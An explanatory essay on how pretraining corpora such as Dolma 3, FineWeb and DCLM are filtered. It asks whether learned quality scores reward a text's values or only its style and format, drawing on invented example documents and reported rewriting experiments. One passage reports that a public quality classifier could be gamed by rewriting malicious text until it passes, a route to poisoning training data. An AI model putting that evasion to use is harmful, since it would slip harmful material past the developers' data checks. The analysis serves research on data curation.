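# Do pretraining quality filters see the values a text carries or only its form?

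## How text is selected for training a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in two phases. The first, pretraining, adjusts the model to predict trillions of tokens of general text. The second, fine-tuning, is much shorter and uses chosen examples of the behaviour the developers want. Most pretraining text comes from the public web, and before pretraining begins, developers discard nearly all the web text they collect.

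Quality filters do much of this sorting. They are automatic rules or models that keep or drop a document based on an estimate of how good it is. A learned quality filter gives each document a quality score, and developers rank the documents by score and cut the list off at a chosen point. There is less agreement about what the score should measure than about using one. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* report, which describes a large open corpus the company built, notes that "high quality" is "not a very well defined term". A text can be good because it is clearly written, teaches something, or expresses decent values, and a score could depend strongly on clear writing but not at all on decency.

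### One page through the pipeline

A web page enters the selection process when a crawler, a program that follows links and stores what it finds, copies it. Most open corpora start from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has crawled the web since 2007. Its November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, gives an unusually full public account of what happens next. The web part of its corpus, Dolma 3, began with 104 Common Crawl archives from 2013 to 2024. They held 252.6 billion documents, many of them repeated captures of the same page. The final training mix contained 3.15 billion distinct web documents, about one for every eighty in the archives.

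The crawler stores the rose page with its menus, cookie notice and layout code, so an extraction program first has to pull out the article. Common Crawl also supplies ready-made plain text, but Hugging Face found it full of leftover menus. For one crawl, that text came to about 254 billion tokens, compared with 200 billion from a stricter extractor, and models trained on the smaller version performed better.

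Next, a blocklist filters out pages by their web address, without using their text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of 4.6 million domains. In most pipelines, a small classifier then estimates how likely the text is to be English, and both Dolma 3 and FineWeb require a score of at least 0.65. A set of rules then removes pages that are very short or very long, contain too few letters, or are repetitive.

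Deduplication removes exact copies and near-copies. Exact copies are easy to find because identical texts give identical hashes (short numerical fingerprints). For near-copies, FineWeb's method breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words, computes 112 hash values from them and arranges these in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight values agree in at least one group. If the similarity of their word runs is *s*, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 56% at a similarity of 0.7 and 92% at 0.8. These methods compare characters and words, so if someone reworded the whole rose page, both versions would stay in the dataset.

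The table gives the losses in Dolma 3. Its developers ran the language check late because it is slow. The last three figures follow from the document counts in *Olmo 3*.

| Stage | What the test looks at | Share of starting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Banned words in the address | 0.9% |
| Length | Very short or very long documents | 40.4% |
| Symbols | Too few letters and digits | 22.1% |
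| Internal repetition | Repeated text within a page | 12.5% |
| Boilerplate lines | Phrases such as "items in cart" | 2.8% |
| Language check | Probability of English | 2.4% |
| Sentence rules | Many capitalised words, suspect strings | 3.7% |
| Exact duplicates | Identical text | 10.3% |
| Near duplicates | Shared word runs | 1.2% |
| Quality cut and final sampling | Quality score, topic | 2.6% |

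Two of these figures are misleading. The language check looks minor only because other rules had already removed most of what it would have caught. It discards around half of all documents in RefinedWeb, where it runs early, and it removed 62% of web pages by size in *Dolma* (2024), the first corpus of the Dolma series. The quality cut looks minor because it comes last, but together with the final sampling it removes two-thirds of the documents that reach that stage.

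Up to that point, no test in the table depends on what a page asserts. The rose page passes because it is in English, has a reasonable length and is the most recent copy. A page that recommended poisoning the neighbour's roses would also pass if it met those criteria.

After deduplication, one classifier assigns the rose page to one of 24 topics (here "Home and Hobbies"), and another gives it a quality score. Dolma 3's developers split each topic into twenty tiers by score and discarded the bottom 40%, so the page's score is compared only with those of other hobby pages.

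Some pipelines add a toxicity filter, which is a word list or classifier meant to remove insulting, obscene, hateful or threatening text. C4, a web corpus from 2019, drops every page that contains a word from a list of "bad words". Dolma uses classifiers trained on Jigsaw, a collection of labelled online comments, to detect hateful material and sexual or otherwise explicit material. One of them tagged about 1% of the data for removal. Neither Dolma 3 nor FineWeb lists such a step for web pages, beyond the blocklist of adult sites.

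When a pipeline uses both toxicity and quality filters, the quality filter usually removes far more text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran several filters over samples of a 2024 crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. Three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of these mentions. Two quality filters, one modelled on Wikipedia and one on pages that Reddit users had linked to, removed between 11% and 45%.

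The last step is to decide how much text to take from each source. Web pages make up 76% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Dolma 3's final mix, academic PDFs 14% and code 7%, with mathematics and encyclopedia text making up the rest. To set these proportions, the developers trained many very small models on different mixtures, measured how well each predicted the answers to test questions, and used the results to calculate which mixture was predicted to do best. This procedure gave science and software much more weight than they have on the web.

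Other corpora lose text at comparable rates. FineWeb had 36 trillion tokens after its blocklist, language check and first filtering rules, 20 trillion after deduplication and 15 trillion at the end. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a 501-billion-parameter model, the English web partition starts at 101 trillion tokens. Deduplication cuts it to 47 trillion, filtering rules then cut it to 15 trillion, and a quality classifier leaves 6.7 trillion.

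### Rules, reference sets and distilled ratings

Rule-based filters, which FineWeb relies on, apply fixed tests that anyone can read. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) computed more than fifty statistics on two versions of an old crawl, one of them visibly worse and full of adverts and keyword lists. They set thresholds where the two versions diverged, then tested each candidate filter by ablation, which means training models that differ in only one respect, here the filter applied to their data. The three rules that performed best remove a document if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together these rules cut about 22% of tokens from the crawl used for testing.

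Rules of this type respond to layout, which varies by genre. When Reflection's developers applied a standard set to the mathematics, code and science pages they had already selected as valuable, the rules would have deleted 80–88% of the tokens in each category.

Another approach is to train a classifier to treat a reference set, often Wikipedia or books, as high-quality text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the method as widely adopted and names GPT-3, Llama and PaLM among the models whose pipelines used it. The corpus DCLM-Baseline is a well-documented example. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) used a reference set that combined a collection of instructions and answers with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. They trained a classifier to distinguish this set from random web pages and kept the 10% of documents that scored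 highest. The whole pipeline reduced a pool of 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion.

The third method distils a language model's ratings into a smaller model. Developers write a rubric, have the language model rate a sample of documents by it, and train the smaller model on those ratings to score the whole corpus. Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb-Edu this way. Llama 3 rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the team kept pages that the smaller model scored at 3 or more. This removed 92% of FineWeb and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

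These corpora remain in use. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), on language models small enough to run on a phone, combines Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu and keeps their filters. It adds a score that estimates each sample's effect on the abilities the developers want, rather than its general quality.

It is harder to say how far the commercial laboratories do the same. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports for measures against harmful text and sorted these into eight kinds, including quality filters, toxicity classifiers, word rules and address blocklists. The reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 mentioned none of them, and most developers did not release their filtering code. Detailed evidence about quality filters therefore comes mainly from open corpora.

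### Scores that repeat documents

A quality score can also determine how many times a document appears in training. Dolma 3's developers drew a curve for each topic that gives the number of copies for a document at quality percentile *x*. The curve is zero below *a* = 0.4. Above that it follows

$$f(x) = C\,(x-a)^{p}\,e^{\lambda (x-a)}$$

where *C*, *p* and *λ* are constants that the developers solve for separately in each topic. The area under the curve has to yield the number of tokens wanted from the topic, and no tier may appear more than seven times on average. In one example the top 5% of documents appear seven times each. Tests on models with one billion parameters favoured this over a flat cut-off at every level of repetition tried.

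Beam uses a gentler version that keeps the top nine of twenty tiers and repeats the best text about twice. Its developers report that this used computing power roughly 10% more efficiently than sampling the same tiers evenly. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual successor to FineWeb, instead repeats documents according to how many copies the crawl contained. It sets the weight for each number of copies by how often the quality filters rejected documents with that many copies.

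Repeating high-scoring pages increases the effect of whatever the score responds to. If the rose page scores in the top tier of its topic, the model may train on it seven times, while an equally accurate page at the 38th percentile is left out.

### Form, subject, stance and intent

Four separate properties of a text might affect the score a filter gives it. Form is how the text is written, including its grammar, register, layout, length and genre conventions. Subject is what the text is about. Stance is what it endorses or condemns. Intent is what the writer means it to do, such as inform, incite or deceive.

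A text's topic, register, stance and intent can vary independently. Two essays on the same war, in the same sober register, can take opposite sides, and a writer may condemn a massacre out of grief or in order to start another one. Whether a text is "harmful" can depend on any of the four, and studies define the term differently, so a count of harmful text means little without the definition used.

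Philosophers distinguish between using a slur, as when a writer calls somebody by it, and mentioning it, as when a writer reports that somebody else did. A bare word list treats both cases alike because the letters are the same. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* notes that such lists remove too much legal and medical text.

### Four invented documents

The following four documents are invented. Each one sets form against values in a different way.

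A 3,000-word essay with headings, footnotes and a courteous tone might argue that a well-documented genocide never happened. Its form is excellent for a history essay, but it clears the killers and is written to deceive. A filter that measured values would lower its score however well it was written.

The profane post comes from a forum where several users are mocking a stranger's stammer. In four lines of lower-case swearing, it tells them to leave her alone. Every word list would flag it, but a filter that selected for values would keep it because its anger is in defense of the person being mocked.

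A court ruling that convicts a man of murder might quote and condemn two paragraphs of the manifesto in which he urged others to kill. A filter that selected text by the values it expresses would keep the whole ruling, including the quotation, but would reject the same two paragraphs if a sympathiser posted them with approval.

A piece of first-aid advice reads, in part, "If hand burn, put under cool water twenty minute. No ice, no butter." The advice is right despite the broken grammar. A filter that selected text for its values would keep it, because the writer wants to help and following the advice would help.

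A filter can reject text without deleting it. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Llama 3's developers detect toxic text but keep it, and use the labels at a later stage. The order of the scores is therefore a better test than whether a document is removed. If the scores depended on values, the denial essay would rank below the other three documents. If they depended only on form, the essay and the ruling would rank above the post and the first-aid advice.

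## What a quality score is defined to measure

Learned quality scores measure either how closely a document resembles a reference set or how highly a language model would rate it under a written rubric. Either kind of score could reflect values if developers filled the reference set with humane writing or wrote a rubric that deducted points for incitement.

### Resemblance as a likelihood ratio

The classifier in a resemblance filter trains on equal numbers of documents from the reference set and from a web crawl. The score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a document belongs to the reference set.

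Let $p_{HQ}(x)$ be the probability of drawing document *x* from the reference set (HQ stands for "high quality") and $p_{LQ}(x)$ the probability of drawing it from the crawl. Since the groups are equally large, Bayes' rule gives the best possible estimate:

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{HQ}(x) + p_{LQ}(x)}$$

Dividing top and bottom by $p_{LQ}(x)$ turns this into

$$s(x) = \frac{r(x)}{r(x) + 1}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{LQ}(x)}$$

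The score increases with the likelihood ratio *r*, so ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by *r*. As *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* points out, a document ranks higher both for being common in the reference set and for being rare on the web.

The effect is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that a thousand documents from each collection included the following (all figures are invented).

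| Kind of document | Reference set | Web crawl | Ratio *r* | Score *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long formal essay with footnotes | 300 | 20 | 15 | 0.94 |
| Plain news report | 300 | 300 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Short lower-case post with swearing | 1 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The genocide-denial essay scores 0.94 because it belongs in the first row, and the profane post defending the stammerer scores 0.02 because it belongs in the last. The news report is as typical of the reference set as the essay, but it scores far lower because news reports are very common on the web.

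The table treats all formal essays alike, but an ideal classifier would use every difference between the two collections, including differences in what their essays endorse. Suppose that one in 100,000 formal essays in the reference set denies a documented genocide, compared with one in 1,000 on the web. The ratio for such essays is then a hundredth of 15, or 0.15, and their score drops to 0.13. This is still higher than the profane post's score, but low enough for most filters to reject them. The formula therefore allows a resemblance score to depend on a text's stance.

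In practice the training sample is too small for this. Li and colleagues trained their classifiers on 200,000 documents from each side, which at the invented rates would include about four denial essays from the web and at most one from the reference set. Their classifier also works with single words and pairs of adjacent words, and an essay that denies a massacre shares most of those with one that documents it.

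### What the reference sets contain

Half of the reference set behind DCLM-Baseline consists of instructions and answers from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection, and the other half consists of posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". For each Reddit question, Li and colleagues took the answer with the highest karma (a score derived from users' votes), provided it had at least 5 karma and the thread had at least three comments. If answers tied, they took the longest. They did not require an answer to be true or harmless, but voters may care about both, so some of their preferences could still influence the classifier.

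Li and colleagues chose the instruction-and-forum set because it performed best of the four reference sets they tested. They filtered the same web data with each set, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each result, and averaged the model's performance on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The instruction-and-forum set scored 41.0, a mixture modelled on GPT-3's reference data 37.5, Wikipedia 35.7, and a collection of pages linked from Reddit 34.7. They also found that human judgments of quality had only limited value for selecting good training data.

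The *Beam Model Technical Report* takes a similar approach. Beam's developers trained their own classifier because existing ones agreed only weakly with quality judgments, but they also tested each classifier by training models on the data it favoured. Both tests ranked the classifiers in the same order, and the developers' own classifier made training 1.35 times as efficient as DCLM's. They ultimately judge a quality score by how well the resulting model performs. By that standard, a preference for decent text would count in a classifier's favour only if it happened to help with the tasks.

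A classifier picks up any feature that separates the two groups, whether or not its developers intended it. Li and colleagues deleted the headings "See Also" and "References" from their Wikipedia sample because at least one of them appears in 90% of articles, and the classifier could have relied on them. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports that a classifier trained on OpenOrca, another collection of instructions and answers, had learned to treat short texts as higher quality, since OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web documents. The researchers noticed this bias only afterwards, and it disappeared only when they chose web documents of similar length for comparison.

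Genre can also affect a quality score. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes DCLM's reference set as dominated by instruction and question-and-answer text. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) inspected the extreme scores from a classifier trained the same way as DCLM's, and the results suggested that it had learned to treat news articles and other text outside the question-and-answer format as low quality.

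In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) define quality more explicitly than most, as text that is structured and rich in knowledge. They build their reference sets from exam questions, instructions and conversations with assistants in many languages. For negative examples, they sample ordinary web pages, which they assume are mostly neither structured nor rich in knowledge.

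Some of their filters score a document from only its first 512 tokens, on the assumption that these represent the rest. That is a little under 400 English words, or about an eighth of the 3,000-word denial essay. If the essay opened with a fair summary of the historical record and the denial came later, such a filter would score only the summary.

### What the rubrics reward

The rubric behind FineWeb-Edu is the best known. Penedo and colleagues gave Llama 3 an extract from a web page and asked how useful it would be for teaching at primary or grade school, with points that add up:

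- The first point is for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements.
- The second is for material that bears on education but may be superficial, disorganised or incoherent.
- The third requires a coherent text that is "appropriate for educational use" and introduces concepts from school curricula.
- The fourth requires a clear and consistent style, little irrelevant material and a level no higher than grade school, as in a textbook chapter with exercises.
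- The fifth is for outstanding teaching material with detailed reasoning, thorough insight and nothing beside the point.

The model then justifies its total in up to 100 words and gives the score. Penedo and colleagues chose this additive scale because it worked better than a single overall rating. They specified school level to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

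The prompt does not mention harm, truth or the writer's purpose. The closest phrase is "appropriate for educational use", in the criterion for the third point, which a page needs to be kept. A rater could withhold that point from the genocide denial essay if it judged the essay unfit for schoolchildren, but if it applied the phrase only to level and coverage, it would award the point and the essay would stay in. The first-aid advice on burns covers a school topic, but its broken grammar would probably limit it to two points. The profane post would probably get no points.

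To extend Llama 3's ratings to the whole corpus, Penedo and colleagues used an existing embedding model to turn each page into a list of numbers, then fitted a linear regression to predict the rating from those numbers. They used 410,000 ratings for fitting and 50,000 for testing. At a cut-off of 3 points, the small model reached an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of pages selected by the model that Llama 3 had rated 3 or higher with the share of pages rated 3 or higher that the model selected. The score therefore measures agreement with Llama 3, not whether Llama 3's ratings were right.

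*TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) builds the same assumption into its mathematics. It gives every document a quality label *f(x)*, whose value is whatever a language model answers when given the FineWeb-Edu prompt.

Ratings can also come from comparisons. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, showed GPT-3.5 pairs of texts and asked which had the more polished and beautiful style, which contained more facts and trivia, which had more educational value, and which required more expertise. From 250,000 pairs for each question they trained a smaller model to give every text a score *s* such that

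$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_B - s_A)}}$$

Two texts with equal scores have an even chance of winning, and a lead of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%.

The prompt for the "facts" criterion covers how many facts a text contains and how obscure they are, but not whether they are true. Wettig and colleagues found that adding "trivia" to the prompt helped GPT-3.5 choose facts about niche topics and fictional worlds. A text can therefore score well with statements that are true only in a novel. For style, their hand-picked good examples included Supreme Court decisions and famous speeches, and the bad ones included restaurant reviews and spam. They warn that the ratings do not measure a text's "social or literary value".

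In *Edu-QuRating*, a later method based on this one, Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) added a criterion for factual accuracy, which covers correctness, precision, consistency and the absence of unsupported claims. They had GPT-4.1-mini compare excerpts on this and other educational criteria. For pretraining, they kept documents that scored above the median on accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, which left 16% of a corpus that was already educational.

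The denial essay ought to lose on this criterion if the excerpt contains the false historical claim and the judge model can identify it as false. The criterion would have less effect on the killer's manifesto, because a call to murder urges action and need not contain factual errors.

Garrod and colleagues also wrote a rubric for beginners' reading material that rewards affirming language and inclusive representation. Both are values, but the team did not use this rubric to filter pretraining text.

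| Filter | What earns a high score | Mentions harm? | Mentions truth? | Mentions intent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | Resemblance to instruction data and popular explanations | No | No | No |
| FineWeb-Edu | Usefulness for teaching at school | No | No | No |
| QuRating | Style, facts and trivia, educational value, expertise | No | No | No |
| Edu-QuRating, pretraining filter | Accuracy, engagement, teaching structure | No | Yes | No |

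Nvidia's Nemotron projects draw on the same ideas. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) combines several classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu's and one based on DCLM, because they favour different pages. Only 368 of the top thousand web domains were common to both. *Nemotron-H* (2025) rates documents from 0 to 3 for educational content and sorts the better ones by difficulty. The rubric in *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) covers grammar and fluency, educational value and advertising. The advertising criterion marks down text meant to sell something, which is closer to judging intent than anything in the table.

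Some prompts mention harm. Li and colleagues tested one with four questions, including whether the text was free from harmful content. The model had to accept a document that met "most criteria", so a harmful text could pass on the other three. Models trained on the text it selected did worse than those trained on the simple word-based classifier's selections, and Li and colleagues dropped the prompt. *FIRE* (2025) includes a question that excludes harmful, racist and sexist content, but uses it to evaluate text that its raters had already selected.

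### Moving away from ordinary web text

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* tested whether a resemblance filter makes training data more like the reference set. The researchers, from Apple and the University of Oxford, scored a web corpus against several reference sets, kept different top-scoring fractions, and trained models with 350 million parameters on them. They measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and how well it predicted the text of the reference set.

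Stricter filtering generally improved the answers. If it did so by bringing the data closer to the reference set, the models should also have become steadily better at predicting that set, but this happened only when ARC-Easy itself was the reference set. With the others, prediction improved under mild filtering, then worsened as the cut-off tightened. For two of them, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered data.

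The likelihood ratio explains this. A filter with threshold *τ* keeps web documents for which *r(x)* is at least *τ*. The distribution of the kept text can be written as a reweighted version of the reference set:

$$p_{kept}(x) = w(x)\,p_{HQ}(x), \qquad w(x) \propto \begin{cases} 1/r(x) & \text{if } r(x) \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Any part of the reference set that is also common on the web has a low ratio, so its weight falls to zero as the threshold rises. To check this, the researchers divided KnowledgePile into ten groups by score. As filtering became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring group and sharply worse at predicting the lowest-scoring group.

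They also compared the filter with importance sampling, which selects data to match the reference distribution. With OpenOrca as the reference set, importance sampling produced models that predicted OpenOrca better than the filter's models did but answered the science questions less well.

In a further experiment, the researchers took the fifth of the web corpus that most resembled OpenOrca, which was large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used this fifth as the reference set for another round of filtering, and a model trained on the top 1% of the result reached 53.8%. They conclude that quality filtering is mainly useful for removing bad data at scale.

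The formula gives low scores to text that is common on the web and rare in the reference set, and that is all "bad" means here. Adverts, keyword lists and profane posts fit that description. The polished denial essay scores higher both because it resembles the reference set and because long formal essays are unusual on the web.

The same researchers asked whether the score measures quality at all, and proposed a test. One dataset counts as cleaner than another if a model trained on the clean data predicts even the dirty data better than a model trained on the dirty data does. With perfect training this could never happen, because training on the dirty data would always be the best way to predict it. It can happen in practice because real training is imperfect, and clean data can make the patterns that both datasets share easier to learn.

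As a control, the researchers shuffled the tokens in a growing share of a corpus's documents. The less damaged versions mostly came out as cleaner, as they should. When documents were sorted into bands by quality score, the higher-scoring bands did not consistently come out as cleaner. The average bands came out as cleaner than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%. The researchers infer that the score captures something closer to similarity of style or domain.

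That is good evidence against treating the score as a single scale from bad text to good. It is weak evidence about values, because the test measures how easily a model learns from text. A filter that ranked documents perfectly by decency might also fail the test, since kind writing isn't necessarily easier to learn from than cruel writing.

### The case for blindness, and its weak points

The definitions suggest a simple argument that quality filters do not detect values. The label a filter learns to predict is defined without reference to values, a classifier learns only what predicts its label, and values vary freely among texts that fit the label. If all three premises are true, two essays that match in form and subject will get the same score whatever they endorse.

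However, labels can reflect values that their definitions leave out. Llama 3, which rated pages for FineWeb-Edu, is a chat model trained to avoid harmful output, so it might give a denial essay a lower score without being asked to. Raters do respond to things outside their instructions. Wettig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ignore the language of a text and the order in which the two texts appeared, but it still favoured English and was affected by the order. It also gave high marks for educational value to some pages that were merely about schools.

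Penedo and colleagues published indirect evidence on this. They trained otherwise identical models on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu and measured each model's perplexity on text from many sources. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and it tends to rise when the training data contained little text of that kind. On nine sources from the "manosphere", a network of largely anti-feminist online communities, the educational filter raised perplexity by 14% to 32%. If Llama 3 had given texts lower scores for misogyny itself, the increase should have been larger on these sources than on ordinary informal text.

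Perplexity rose 25% on a general sample of Reddit and 23% on the web corpus C4. The smallest of the nine increases was on a forum for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate and often blame women for it. By far the largest were on tweets. Perplexity nearly doubled on a set of tweets labelled "white" and rose from 247 to 575 on tweets in African American English. The filter seems to discard informal writing, and there is little sign that it is harsher on hostile writing. But we cannot tell from perplexity which pages Llama 3 marked down, and the forums differ from Reddit in subject and length as well as in hostility. A more direct test would give the rater pairs of texts that match in form but express opposite stances.

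Even if Llama 3 did penalise harmful essays, the small model that scores the corpus would have to learn to do the same from examples. If one page in 10,000 were a polished defence of atrocity, about 41 of the 410,000 ratings used to train the small model would be for such pages. The model could get all of them wrong with hardly any effect on its overall error, so its developers would have no reason to notice.

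A classifier learns only what predicts its label, almost by definition, but values can still affect its scores. Insults are rarer in encyclopedias than on the web, so a classifier trained on Wikipedia can learn to give pages that contain them lower scores. Most of those pages may well be cruel, but a profane post that uses the same words to protect someone would also score lower. Researchers can measure how much a score depends on such wording by rewriting documents and scoring them again.

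The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that values vary freely among texts that fit the label. Textbooks and encyclopedias pass through editors, while people post much of their abuse in haste. A text that teaches falsehoods is also arguably not educational, in which case a rubric for educational value covers truth without naming it. Garrod and colleagues partly tested this by comparing FineWeb-Edu's scores with their own six ratings of the same documents, including one for factual accuracy. They found correlations between 0.04 and 0.33. All the documents had already passed FineWeb-Edu's filter, which tends to weaken correlations, and the accuracy ratings also come from a model. Still, the educational score appears to be a poor substitute for a check on accuracy.

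When form and values are correlated, a filter can reduce the share of harmful text without detecting any of it. Suppose 2% of short posts and 0.2% of formal essays are harmful, and a corpus has nine posts for every essay. About 1.8% of its documents are harmful. A filter that scores only form and reverses the proportions, leaving nine essays for every post, lowers that share to about 0.4%.

Among the essays, one in 500 is still harmful, and a harmful essay is as likely to pass the filter as a harmless one. If the developers also repeat their top-scoring documents, as Dolma 3's developers do, the two are equally likely to appear seven times.

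## Whether quality scores follow style or subject matter

A researcher can separate form from content by rewriting a document so that its presentation changes but its information stays the same, then scoring both versions. If the score measured only the information, both versions would get the same number.

### Rewriting web pages as Wikipedia articles

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, an open language model, rewrite 100,000 randomly chosen FineWeb pages as imitation Wikipedia articles. They instructed it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, stay within 10% of the original length and change only style and formatting.

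They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two that Nvidia built for its Nemotron-CC corpus. All three predict how a language model would rate a text's educational value from 0 to 5.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Increase | Pages at 2 or below that pass a cut-off of 3 once rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 | 6% |
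| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 | 5% |

In the paper's abstract, rewriting would reverse the FineWeb-Edu filter's decision on about 7% of documents, but the figure in the body and table is 6%. The body counts only pages that originally scored 2 or less, so the abstract's figure may also include pages that started between 2 and 3. It may also be the Mixtral figure, used by mistake. Either way, rewriting gets roughly one page in fifteen through the filter.

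Individual pages' score changes differ widely from the average. In the published examples, a customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76, and a blog post containing a three-line haiku about rain went from −0.04 to 1.79, though neither the review nor the haiku teaches a child anything more after the rewrite. A lesson plan on binary code, which already scored 4.17, slipped to 4.15.

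The three classifiers are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Nemotron-CC* reports that Nvidia trained its two classifiers on the same 460,000 sample pages that FineWeb-Edu's developers used, though with ratings from different language models. All three also use the same embedding model, so they may share its weaknesses. The experiment did not include a resemblance filter such as DCLM's.

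### How much the shift matters

FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 8% of FineWeb's text. If it keeps a similar share of pages, letting in another 6% of all pages would make the selection about three-quarters larger, even though a score increase of 0.3 on a five-point scale is modest. More than nine pages in ten stay on the same side of the cut-off, but most web pages score so far below 3 that hardly any rewriting could lift them over it.

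Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that malicious writers could exploit this to get their material into training data. FineWeb-Edu's classifier is public, so anyone can score a draft, rewrite it and score it again until it passes.

Some of the increase may be deserved. FineWeb-Edu's rubric gives points for coherence and clear writing, so a rewrite that makes a muddled page clearer and more coherent earns them. *Nemotron-CC* provides evidence that such rewriting can improve training data. Nvidia's developers rewrote low-scoring pages in Wikipedia style, using a different prompt and a smaller model, and then trained two models with 8 billion parameters, one on data that included the original pages and one on data that included the rewrites. The model trained with the rewrites had higher average accuracy over ten tasks (54.0% versus 52.5%) but lower accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice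 exam questions (47.1% versus 48.2%). The developers had not checked the rewrites against the originals, and they suspect that some rewrites introduced false information.

Other developers also expect this kind of rewriting to do more than change the style. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a paper on Portuguese training data, describes its encyclopedic rewrites as "improving clarity and structure". To separate clarity from style, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz would have needed a second set of equally clear rewrites in a different style, such as that of a friendly letter. If the letters' quality scores had risen as much as those of the imitation articles, clarity would explain the result.

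The rewrites also change who is speaking. The tea reviewer writes "I", but the rewrite describes what "a user" did and felt. The rewritten haiku post refers to its writer as "the author". This matters little for a tea review, but it would matter for the killer's manifesto. "Kill them" would become "The author calls on readers to kill them", which describes incitement instead of inciting. The text's stance would change along with its form, and either change could explain a higher score. An experiment on harmful text would therefore have to keep the original voice.

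### What the human ratings add

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked whether the problem lay in the small classifiers or in the language model ratings used to train them. They had master's students from a language-processing course rate 100 pages under FineWeb-Edu's rubric, with three students rating each page. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's. The researchers conclude that much of the problem comes from the language model, which rates pages too highly.

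The 100 pages were not typical of the web. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz first picked pages whose classifier score changed most between the original and the rewrite. From these they drew a sample spread evenly across Llama's possible scores, 0 to 5. Such a sample averages 2.5, about twice the classifiers' average for ordinary pages.

This way of sampling could produce part of the gap by itself. Any rater makes errors, and a page is more likely to get a very high score when the error is upward. A second rater who is equally strict on average will usually score such a page closer to the typical score. Since the sample contained far more high-scoring pages than the web does, the students could have given lower scores than Llama even if Llama were no more generous than they were. The 0.77 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much Llama overrates ordinary pages.

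The comparison also does not show that Llama gives higher scores for style, because its scores may be equally generous for plain and polished writing. Testing this would require both the students and Llama to rate the original and rewritten versions of each page. To support the claim, Llama's scores would have to rise more than the students' from the original to the rewritten version.

### Which subjects and genres score well

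In a second experiment, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz used an automatic classifier to sort FineWeb pages into 26 subject areas and took 20,000 pages from each. Science was among the areas that FineWeb-Edu scored highest. Rewriting the pages raised the average score in all 26 areas. In "Books and Literature", almost three-quarters of the rewritten pages scored above the median of the originals.

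Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured these preferences in more detail. They labeled every page in a 200-billion-token web corpus with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The format covers a page's style, purpose and place of publication, so the rose page would probably have the format "Tutorial". Knowing one label reveals little about the other.

The team then selected the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens under each of two quality filters, FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's, and compared each category's share of each selection with its share of the corpus. In the table, 1 means the share did not change.

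| Category | Type | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Topic | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Science and technology | Topic | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Health | Topic | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Religion | Topic | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Politics | Topic | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Crime and law | Topic | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Social life | Topic | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Entertainment | Topic | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Games | Topic | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Adult content | Topic | 0.0 | 1.2 |
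| Knowledge article | Format | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Academic writing | Format | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| News article | Format | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Comment section | Format | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Creative writing | Format | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Product page | Format | 0.4 | 0.2 |

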